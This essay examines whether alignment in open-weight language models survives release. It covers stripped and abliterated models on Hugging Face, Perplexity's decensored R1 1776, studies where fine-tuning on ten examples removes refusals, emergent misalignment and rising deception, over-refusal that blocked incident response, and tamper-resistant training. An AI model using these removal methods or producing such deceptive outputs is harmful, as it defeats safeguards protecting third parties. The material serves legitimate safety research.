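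| Change to the 405-billion-weight Llama | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples | 255,000 | 6.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 / 20,000,000 |
| A run a thousand times larger | 255 million | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 / 20,000 |
| Removal without any training | 0 | No training operations | 0 |
| Enough training to reach the threshold | 5.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1 |

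My assumptions about length and repetition could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing the answer.

 The rule would catch a company that spent millions teaching Llama a new language, and miss somebody who stripped its safeguards in an afternoon.

A compute threshold makes sense for deciding who should document training data, since someone who adds trillions of tokens has a lot to document, but it is a poor measure of danger. The broader test that Tse and colleagues describe could in principle cover the removal of safeguards with little compute, because it is based on changes in risk. The wide safety gap that FAR.AI measured in this same Llama model would surely count as significant. The Commission can revise its guidelines more easily than the EU can amend the Act, so it could add a criterion based on such results.

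The Act's rules for AI systems are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they depend on what the system is for. A company that uses a model to sort job applicants has duties that a company using the same model to write poems does not, whatever the model's licence. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes obligations along the supply chain as far as inference providers, the companies that run models for others. Regulators can find such companies much more easily than they could find a criminal with a private copy.

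### What Hugging Face takes down

Hugging Face decides which models to offer for download. Its content policy prohibits content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" and material designed to gain unauthorised access to systems, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The company can remove files and suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which announced an earlier version of the policy, Hugging Face promised to intervene in disputes between users and the owners of files "only when necessary".

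Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Transformer* on 11 November 2026 that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as stripped or uncensored in July, and that many remained (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its uploader advertised for offensive cyber operations. It left up other models by the same uploader, including one that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, according to 何 (2026), who summarised the *Transformer* report in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*.

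Hugging Face may be judging models by their advertised purpose. A general model without refusals doesn't attempt to generate malware until somebody asks it to, so it arguably complies with the policy, while one advertised for attacks does not. If so, an uploader can comply by changing only the model's description. But this wouldn't explain why a GLM-5.3 derivative that 何 also describes remained on the site, since its uploader claimed to have tested it successfully at producing ransomware.

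One argument for leaving stripped models online is that they are useful for research and security work. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Transformer that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an interest in saying so, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert who sees clear risks in publishing these models, also says they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

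Taking a model down may also just move it to another site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that when the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, its users organised to save them and uploaded thousands to Hugging Face. These were image models, many used for sexual deepfakes, but people can copy language models in the same way.

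Hugging Face has much more control over models that run on Spaces, its cloud service, because it can filter requests and answers there. The non-profit AI Forensics found output moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Seven of nine popular image-editing Spaces complied with a request to undress a woman in a test picture, although Hugging Face prohibits sexual images made without consent. The audit shows that a well-known company with a written policy can run models for the public and leave most of them without a basic safeguard, but it doesn't show how well Spaces for language models are protected.

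### If nobody takes up the duty

On this view, the developer is claiming that the model will be part of a safe system if whoever runs it adds suitable safeguards. When an operator adds none, the claim isn't false, but it describes only the released file, and no one can use it to judge whether that operator's system is safe.

It is also unclear who is then responsible. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should morally bear some of the cost of misuse, since they profit from good uses, but that the law has no way to make them. A developer can't get rid of a duty just by announcing that someone else now has it, and remains responsible if nobody takes it on.

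A developer could make the conditional claim more useful by publishing two sets of results, one with its recommended guard running and one without. If the model is acceptable without the guard, the public doesn't have to rely on later holders to run it. If the model is acceptable only with the guard, the developer is releasing it on the assumption that holders will run the guard, while knowing that some won't.

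## The view that each holder should choose the model's values

Some people think better of a developer for leaving holders free to retrain its model. They think no company has the standing to fix one set of values for everybody, so a model people can change is better than one they can't. On this view, a developer's alignment claim describes the model's starting point, and whoever holds the weights may decide which values to keep.

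### Hartford's case for uncensored models

Eric Hartford, who retrains open models and publishes the results, argued for this view in *Uncensored Models* (2023). Many open models of the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, so they inherited OpenAI's decisions about what to decline. Hartford thought they had also picked up the outlook of American popular culture and a liberal political slant.

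"Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he wrote, giving Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims as examples. He doubted that there is one correct alignment, and saw no reason why it should be OpenAI's if there is. He also complained that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel in which characters commit murder. He argued that a model on his own computer should do what he wants, just as his toaster and his car do. He proposed "composable alignment", in which each group starts from a model that follows instructions but has no alignment of its own, then adds the values it wants.

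Hartford calls OpenAI's alignment "pretty good" for general purposes and wants public chatbots to resist dangerous questions. His disagreement is over who should choose a model's values once it runs on somebody's own machine.

The argument from ownership is fairly weak, since owning a car doesn't settle how fast one may drive it past a school. The argument that developers lack the standing to choose a model's values is much better. A developer can't avoid taking positions. If someone asks a model whether abortion is wrong, it can answer, present several views or decline, and each will look partisan to somebody. The people affected didn't elect the company and usually can't find out how it decided. Customers of a hosted service who object can complain or leave, while people who have the weights can also change how the model answers.

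Composable alignment assumes a neutral starting point, which may not exist. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* describes a *Nature* study that tested models in the languages of 37 countries and found that state control of the media can influence their answers through the training text. Removing a model's refusals would not remove that influence. A commenter on Hartford's essay asked how he could recognise a biased answer without substituting a bias of his own. Hartford could reply that people are entitled to retrain a model to have the bias they choose, but they still couldn't justifiably call the result unbiased.

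### Censorship in DeepSeek and Kimi models

The case for retraining a model is most persuasive when its developer has trained it to express values that many users would reject. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require models to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and forbid them from challenging state authority, according to *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025). Chinese developers have to follow these rules even if they disagree with them.

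CAISI, the US government centre that helped test Kimi K3's hacking, has measured some of the results. It asked models politically sensitive questions and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points their answers agreed with. In November 2025, answers in Chinese from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them, about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In English the figure was only 7%, and CAISI found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic.

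The 26% score may understate the censorship, because a model can also censor by evading the question. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports a test by the site SpeechMap.ai that counted how many of 50 questions on subjects sensitive in China successive DeepSeek models answered completely. In Chinese, the V3 model of December 2024 answered 52%, the original R1 of January 2025 answered 30%, and R1-0528, released that May, answered 2%, or one question. R1-0528 remained relatively open in English. China Media Project connects the change to DeepSeek's success, which drew official attention and led local governments to adapt its models, 72 of them by the end of February 2025.

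American developers aren't neutral either. In a test reported by Fortune (2026), ten commercial models, most of them American, refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about Xi Jinping, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests. Someone who wants a flyer can therefore switch to another service, but only while some company still allows it.

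### What happened when Perplexity retrained R1

Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1 but decided that it first had to reduce the model's bias and censorship, eWeek reported. In early 2025 it retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and published the new weights as R1 1776, a name that symbolised freedom of information. Perplexity claims in the model card, *R1 1776*, that the model gives "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". It tested the model on more than a thousand sensitive examples, with people and language models as judges, and reports that the model's mathematics and reasoning were as good as before.

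Independent researchers confirmed that the censorship was gone from R1 1776, at least in English. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that the original R1 censored, after discarding any that one of three American models flagged as harmful. R1 answered nearly all of these prompts with stock statements praising China and refused the rest, while R1 1776 did neither on any of them.

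The claim that R1 1776 is accurate had less support. On a sample of 600 prompts, Naseh and colleagues had two OpenAI models judge whether R1 or R1 1776 gave the more factual answer. One judge preferred the original R1 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08, but according to the judge he was neither.

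This comparison is a little unfair to Perplexity. The original R1 would normally have censored its answers to these prompts, so the researchers used a special prompt to make it answer properly. An ordinary user would have received a slogan instead. The researchers also report that R1's answers were closer than R1 1776's to those of another OpenAI model in 70% of cases. This is weak evidence of bias in R1 1776, because similarity to an American company's model is a strange test of neutrality.

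The retraining helped Chinese speakers less, though they presumably had the most to gain. A few weeks after the release, a tester known as xlr8harder found that R1 1776 refused many requests written in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. Compression may be part of the reason. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. A copy compressed to eight bits per weight refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, while the uncompressed version refused none of them. Perplexity had checked the uncompressed weights, but one of its engineers confirmed that it had been serving a compressed version to its own customers. The company had fixed this fault by 8 April 2025.

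### More aligned or less?

The score A(θ) says how aligned the weights θ are, but R1 1776 can't have a single such score. One has to write

A_i(θ)

where i is the person or organisation whose intentions count. CAISI's measure is a score of this kind. CAISI even calls it a "CCP alignment score", and a model that does well on it is one that most people outside China would call censored. Retraining R1 moved the scores for different parties in opposite directions.

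| Whose intentions count | Original R1 | R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, working under Chinese rules | Follows them closely | Follows them less |
| A local government that wants the official line | Suitable | Unsuitable |
| Perplexity | Unusable without changes | Much closer, except when compressed |
| Someone asking about Tiananmen in English | Often a slogan or a refusal | A full answer, sometimes with errors |
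| Someone asking in Chinese | Few complete answers | Many refusals in an early test |

DeepSeek could therefore have called R1 aligned, and Perplexity could have said the same of R1 1776, without either being wrong. Neither claim would help a downloader much unless the company also said whose intentions its model was aligned with.

Anyone who appeals to honesty to settle the matter gives up the idea that holders may choose all of a model's values, because they are treating honesty as a value every model should have, whoever holds it. R1 recited slogans on subjects it could describe in detail and largely accurately, which looks more like concealment than ignorance, while R1 1776's mistakes about Qin Yongmin look like ordinary errors. If honesty is the standard, the retraining would therefore count as having made the model more aligned, even if somewhat less accurate.

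A consistent supporter of holders' choice must also accept retraining that adds censorship. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on it. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores hardly fell. If holding the weights gives someone the right to choose the model's values, a government ministry could do this to Llama as legitimately as Perplexity retrained R1.

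The holder is often not the user, either. When a local government adapts DeepSeek's model for public services, officials choose the values behind the answers citizens get. Perplexity likewise chose for its customers. Hartford's example of a man and his own computer fits the view because the holder and the user are the same person. In a school, an office or a police state, following the view may give the choice to the authority that the user would like to escape.

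### Hugging Face and the blocked investigation

Holders sometimes need a different model because they know something that the developer doesn't. For example, when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion, the guardrails of Claude Opus and Fable blocked its work, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", and its log of more than 17,000 events was full of real attack commands. So the company ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company.

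Hugging Face mentions no retraining of GLM-5.2. It also had no obvious disagreement with Anthropic about values, since both companies presumably want the victim of a break-in to be able to investigate it. But Hugging Face knew who was making the requests, which Anthropic's safeguards couldn't determine. So even someone who thinks Anthropic's values are excellent has a reason to leave some decisions to the holder. A practitioner at Suzu Labs described a similar problem to SC Media, saying that he still uses the older Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models' guardrails increasingly block legitimate analysis.

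Hugging Face adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could solve much of the problem by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. But the filters would still block a company that hadn't arranged this before an attack, and some companies would not want to send stolen passwords to a provider anyway. Dario Amodei, whose company's models did the blocking, accepts that open weights "give customers greater control", according to The Indian Express.

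An intruder who downloads GLM-5.2 gets the same control. (Whether defenders gain more than attackers from this is a separate dispute.)

### People who choose nothing

Hartford ends his essay by telling readers they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter. A court can use that principle to decide whom to blame, but it doesn't help the victims, who didn't choose the model, its values or the person who ran it.

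Hartford asked GPT-4 to write a rebuttal of his essay and published it in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. The rebuttal's first objection is that such models could be misused. Hartford allowed that both sides had some validity but called his own argument stronger "and, of course, correct". The risk of misuse is real. DailyAI reported that ChatGPT and Llama would decline to advise on making drugs or robbing a bank, but that Hartford's retrained version of Mixtral would give such advice.

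The argument about standing also counts against him. If OpenAI has no right to impose its values on a stranger who never agreed to them, it is hard to see how a lone holder has the right to impose a risk of poisoning or blackmail on that stranger. Someone who objects to companies making decisions for other people without being accountable to them should also object when holders do it.

A supporter of the view can answer by dividing a model's values into two groups. Some, such as its religious outlook, politics, manners and willingness to write erotica for adults, mainly concern the person using it. Others, such as refusing to help with nerve agents or ransomware, protect everyone else. The supporter can then say that holders should choose freely in the first group and leave the second unchanged. John Stuart Mill drew much the same line for the law in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that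 society may restrain a person only to prevent harm to others.

This is a good answer, and it fits how models already differ. Rager and colleagues compared the topics that several models refuse and found them similar on illegal activities but very different on politics. Naseh and colleagues similarly distinguish "global" censorship, which nearly all developers practise, from "local" censorship, which reflects the policies of one developer or its government. Perplexity needed to remove only the local kind.

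Harmless requests are harder to separate from harmful ones. Hartford counts curiosity about how bombs work as a harmless use, and for a curious person it is, but a model that answers the curious will also answer a bomber. The law doesn't settle the question either, since a flyer against the ruler may be a crime in one country and legal in another. The subject of a request can also mislead. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and found that an OpenAI model also refused about 83% of them. Many were requests for something harmful that happened to mention China. Training a model to answer the whole collection in the name of free speech would therefore also train it to help with some of those harmful requests.

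### Whether anyone can hold the line

A careful holder of open weights can try to change a model's values without weakening its refusals of dangerous requests. With R1 1776, Perplexity evidently meant to change only R1's politics. The compressed copy that Rager and colleagues tested still refused requests about weapons and human trafficking, which is mildly encouraging, though it had also resumed refusing political questions. Perplexity's model card reports tests of censorship and reasoning, but no test of whether R1 1776 still refuses dangerous requests. Perplexity should have included one, because FAR.AI's researchers found that fine-tuning even on safe answers could destroy a Llama model's refusals.

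Retraining works equally well on a model's politics and on its limits, so a careless or hostile holder can change either. Hartford's proposal, composable alignment, makes this problem worse than it needs to be. It starts with a model that has no refusals, and each group then adds its own. Somebody has to publish that first model, and people who want no limits can use it as it is.

A hosted service could much more easily let customers choose the model's politics and tone while keeping the limits fixed. But the operator would decide which choices to offer, and it may be under orders. Naseh and colleagues found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B refused only 13 of their 10,030 prompts when they ran the downloaded weights, while Alibaba's own website censored the same model much more strictly, so Chinese users who wanted straight answers were better off with the weights.

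Developers of open models might try to get both benefits by making the limits hard to remove and leaving everything else easy to change. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a limit, and the technique would work for any behaviour a developer wanted to protect. If DeepSeek had known how to do this in January 2025, it could have locked in R1's answers about Taiwan, and Perplexity could not have made R1 1776.

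## How much alignment training survives retraining

Perplexity used 40,000 prompts to change R1's political answers, but researchers have removed most of a model's refusals by retraining it on ten examples. They have measured the loss of refusals many times since 2023, in both small and very large models. They know much less about whether a model's honesty or other values survive the same kind of retraining.

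### Ten examples in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the 7-billion-weight chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They wrote 330 requests that the two companies' usage policies forbid and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that got a 5.

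| Data used for retraining | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before / after | Llama 2 7B, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% / 88.8% | 0.3% / 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% / 91.8% | 0.3% / 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none of them harmful | 0% / 87.3% | 0% / 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions | 5.5% / 31.8% | 0.3% / 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such collection | 4.5% / 23.9% | 0.6% / 12.1% |

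The starting figures differ because each data set had its own standing instructions. Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and retraining Llama on them took five updates of the weights. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor a GPT-4 judge flagged the obedience examples, which contained nothing objectionable, so a company that screens its customers' training data could easily miss them.

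The ordinary data did less damage. After training on Alpaca, Llama still gave a safe or only partly harmful answer to about five requests in six. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently got more harmful answers than the rest, so a clinic that tested its retrained model only with questions about weapons might conclude that nothing had changed. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened the refusals more, so two clinics with the same records could end up with models that differ quite a lot in safety.

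Accidental damage can also be nearly total, as it was when FAR.AI tuned a Llama model on safe answers alone. People often retrain models that somebody else has already changed. Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of changes. Someone who downloads such a model may not know which round weakened its refusals, or whether anyone checked them between rounds.

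### Why so little training is enough

A model can learn to refuse by changing little more than the first words of its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests. When they supplied the opening words of a refusal to the base model, which nobody had trained to refuse, its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. For Google's Gemma, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model's training text contains many refusals, and they are seldom followed by compliance.

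To find out whether developers' training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared each chat model with its base model one token at a time. They used a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

D_k = Σ p_k(v) log [ p_k(v) / q_k(v) ]

Here k is the position in the answer, p_k(v) is the chance the chat model gives token v at that position, and q_k(v) is the chance the base model gives it. Suppose the chat model opens with a refusal 96% of the time and the base model does so 5% of the time, and count every other opening as one alternative. Then D₁ is about 2.7. If the chat model gives the most likely next token a 60% chance fifty tokens later, and the base model gives it 50%, D is only about 0.02 there.

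In both Llama and Gemma, the aligned model differed greatly from its base model on the first few tokens of harmful answers and much less after that. Retraining also changed the model most at those early tokens. When Llama was retrained on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn more than refusing at the start of an answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model gets scores for its own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, it is hardly ever penalised for how it would have continued a harmful one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) still found that the effect of a standard method faded after the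 opening, though training in stages made it 2.7 times as strong deeper into the answer.

Qi and Panda's team tested models of about 7 billion weights that answered immediately. Many newer models write a chain of thought first, so the answer starts after a lot of other text. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that in gpt-oss-20b, the chain of thought can make the model refuse or stop it from refusing. The theory of the first few words may therefore explain the refusals of 2024 better than those of 2026, though refusals haven't become noticeably harder to remove.

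### Minutes of work, thousands of copies

In May 2026, the Financial Times used free software to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions on subjects the original had refused to discuss, according to the Irish Times reprint, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the software, said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that this was "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

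The software automates abliteration, a method that edits the weights directly instead of training them further. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News. The security firm 10a Labs traced much of the growth to Weidmann's tool. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that people published about 89 new stripped models a month before the tool came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people or groups making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

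The published counts all show rapid growth, but their totals differ because researchers count different things. NPR's figure covers a single method. 10a Labs counted models stripped by any method and counted compressed copies separately. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, evidently using a wider definition.

Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own. The download figure could be right, since *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found an average of 15,461 downloads for each uncensored model, but a few very popular models can produce an average like that even if most are rarely downloaded. Downloads also don't show how people used the models. 10a Labs looked for applications built on stripped models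 and found 1,643 on GitHub. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and called the rest ambiguous.

Taking down a stripped model usually achieves little, because other people have repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, under separate accounts and often on other sites. Most stripped models are fairly small, though, and those with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on a good laptop, make up 41% of the collection. A large number of stripped models is therefore weak evidence about how many people run a dangerous one.

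### When a narrow lesson changes the whole character

Retraining can change more than refusals. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it advocated the eradication of humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. Nobody had asked the model for anything harmful, so it was doing more than complying with requests it used to refuse.

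The model's rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in twelve open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, so they could subtract the harm that any fine-tuning does. They had both copies complete 240 neutral sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed that sentence with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

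Only two of the twelve models became reliably worse: DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. On a scale of 0 to 10, DeepSeek scored 3.1 points lower in one run and 4.4 lower in another, and Qwen3 scored about one point lower in each. Three more models got worse in one run but not the other. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before the wider change appeared, so stopping training early can often prevent it.

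Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used thirteen sets of training data on eight open models and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour. They measured each change as a share of the room that the model had left to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is how often the original model behaved badly and r′ is how often the retrained one did. If a model deceived in 50% of its answers before retraining and 71% after, Δ is 0.21 / 0.5, or 0.42. The table gives averages over the thirteen data sets. The last column is the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that made sense.

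| Model and billions of weights | Δ, all behaviours | Δ, deception | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3, 14 | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3, 70 | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3, 12 | 0.220 | 0.587 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3, 4 | 0.217 | 0.583 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 | 0.197 | 0.334 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4, 31 | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 |

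Increased deception was the most consistent change, but the original models already deceived in 46 to 70% of their answers on these tests, so Δ makes the rise look more dramatic than it was. Copies trained on harmless answers to the same prompts barely changed, so fine-tuning by itself or the wording of the tests is unlikely to have produced the result.

Qwen3.8 looks almost immune, but Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method reached only part of its unusual architecture, so training all the weights might give a different result. Ministral's high score may partly reflect damage to its abilities, which fell by nearly seven percentage points. The team also trained each model only once on each data set, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how much a second run can differ.

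Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. These findings may not conflict, because Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion weights, and both reliable cases in Schreiber and Goldstein were above 200 billion. The two studies also agree about insecure code more than their headlines suggest. When Domingues and colleagues put Betley's eight questions to their own code-trained models, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00. Training on other data, such as false or flattering answers, changed the same models much more.

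Some researchers doubt that these experiments reveal anything as coherent as a change of character. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless but odd preferences, one set aesthetic and the other scatological. The models gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, about as often as models trained on malicious code had in an earlier study. If harmless data can produce the effect, the effect isn't good evidence that a model has inferred something wicked from its training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended on superficial features of the examples. A difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good ones had seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. When the lengths were matched, models could switch repeatedly between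 aligned and misaligned behavior.

These objections weaken the explanation based on villainous personalities, but they don't support a developer's claim that its model has stable values. If the length of the examples can determine whether a model behaves well, its good behaviour wasn't very stable.

### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

One theory says that alignment training gives way because there is so little of it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to two springs joined end to end, a stiff one for pretraining and a soft one for alignment. Pull on the pair and the soft spring does most of the stretching. Under some simplifying assumptions, they derive

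|D_p| · Δ_p ≈ |D_a| · Δ_a

where |D_p| and |D_a| are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment data, and Δ_p and Δ_a are how far further training moves the model away from each. If the pretraining data is a thousand times as large, the model moves a thousand times as far from its alignment training as from its pretraining.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at several stages of instruction training, then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Returning a model to an earlier stage was easier in every comparison, though in one case the difference was only 0.0002. They also trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe conversations and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training were the safest before the unsafe training and the least safe after it. Safety also fell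 faster at first in models with more weights or more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to single training examples, and argues that those furthest from what the aligned model would have said do most to return it to its behavior before alignment.

If this is right, a developer can't make refusals last just by adding more of the same training. But the unsafe conversations trained the models to give unsafe answers, so some of the fall shows only that this training worked. The decline also slowed once the models were close to where they started, which is better evidence of a pull towards pretraining. Ji and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion weights and say they haven't checked the effect across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

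Drift can't explain emergent misalignment by itself either. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained base models, which have no post-training to lose, on insecure code. Two of these became significantly worse in one run out of two, so the training had given them new behavior.

### Refusals, intentions and values

If "aligned" means that a model refuses harmful requests, very little alignment survives a deliberate attempt to remove it. This holds for models ranging from those small enough to run on a phone to the 405-billion-weight Llama that FAR.AI retrained. Kimi K3.1 Pro is seven times as large as that Llama and would cost more to retrain, but none of these results suggests that its refusals would survive retraining any better. It is harder to predict how much a model's refusals will weaken when it is fine-tuned for ordinary purposes.

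A model mostly stays aligned with its operator's intentions after its refusals are removed. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that some abliterated models keep a "bubbly persona" and cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb. The eager manner that developers train into an assistant evidently remains, whoever is using the model.

Removing a model's refusals may also change its other behaviour. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two models, a Gemma with 26 billion weights and a Qwen with 30 billion, predict whether 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall over 18 weeks. He ran each model with and without its refusals and collected 21,600 predictions. The modified models followed instructions about as well as the originals, but they predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words of doubt when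 asked to criticise their own decisions. The originals never refused this task, so the shift didn't come from answering questions they had previously refused. No version showed skill at predicting the market, so the extra optimism didn't reflect better judgement.

Fafuła is an independent researcher, and his draft covers two models, both stripped by the same person. He settled his list of doubt words only after running the experiment, so the finding based on it is less firm than the rise in optimism, which he had predicted. A fund that used a stripped model only to avoid pointless refusals might still end up taking more risk.

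The evidence about values is thinner and comes mostly from smaller models. Reblitz-Richardson studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer also publishes copies from different stages of training. The model's internal representation of moral content took shape during pretraining, and post-training changed it only once. Its refusals came almost entirely from post-training and drew mainly on a narrow signal that a request was harmful. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusals, the refusal rate on his test fell from 25% to zero, while the moral judgement score barely changed, at 0.75 in one condition and 0.73 in the other.

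This fits the idea that refusing is a separate habit which someone can remove without disturbing much else. But Reblitz-Richardson measured whether the model could tell right from wrong, which is closer to knowledge than to values, and a model that can still do so may help with harmful requests anyway. The four models he examined also didn't all work alike. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals appeared to draw on moral content much more broadly, so removing them might disturb more.

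How much of a model's character survives retraining probably depends on the kind of retraining. Removing refusals seems to leave most of it in place, with side effects such as those Fafuła reported. Training on bad code or false answers can make a model more deceptive without anyone intending it, though the size of the effect varies greatly between models. A developer's claim that its model has stable values covers both kinds of change. For open models with hundreds of billions of weights, the evidence on the second kind comes largely from Schreiber and Goldstein's two susceptible models, whose values did not survive the training.

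## Whether anything can be built in that outlasts release

Retraining a model on ten examples, with twenty cents' worth of computing, can undo ordinary refusal training, so a developer who wants a protection to last has to build it some other way. Researchers have mainly tried two methods. Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for the retraining it is likely to undergo after release. Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training text so that the model never learns what an attacker would want from it.

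### Training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called TAR, which starts from a finished model and has two phases. The first is a form of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove something a model has learned. The developer trains the model until hazardous text produces random patterns in its internal states, and keeps training it to predict ordinary text so that its other abilities survive. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, this phase alone cut accuracy on questions about hazardous biology to 27%, but retraining raised it to 62% on average.

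The second phase is meant to make the loss permanent, and it repeats the same few steps 750 times:

1. Retrain the model for 64 steps on hazardous text, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the safeguard the attacked version still has.
3. Go back to the weights from before the attack, and adjust them in the direction that would have left the attacked version safer.
4. In the same adjustment, penalise any loss of ability on ordinary text.

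In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[ L_safe(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

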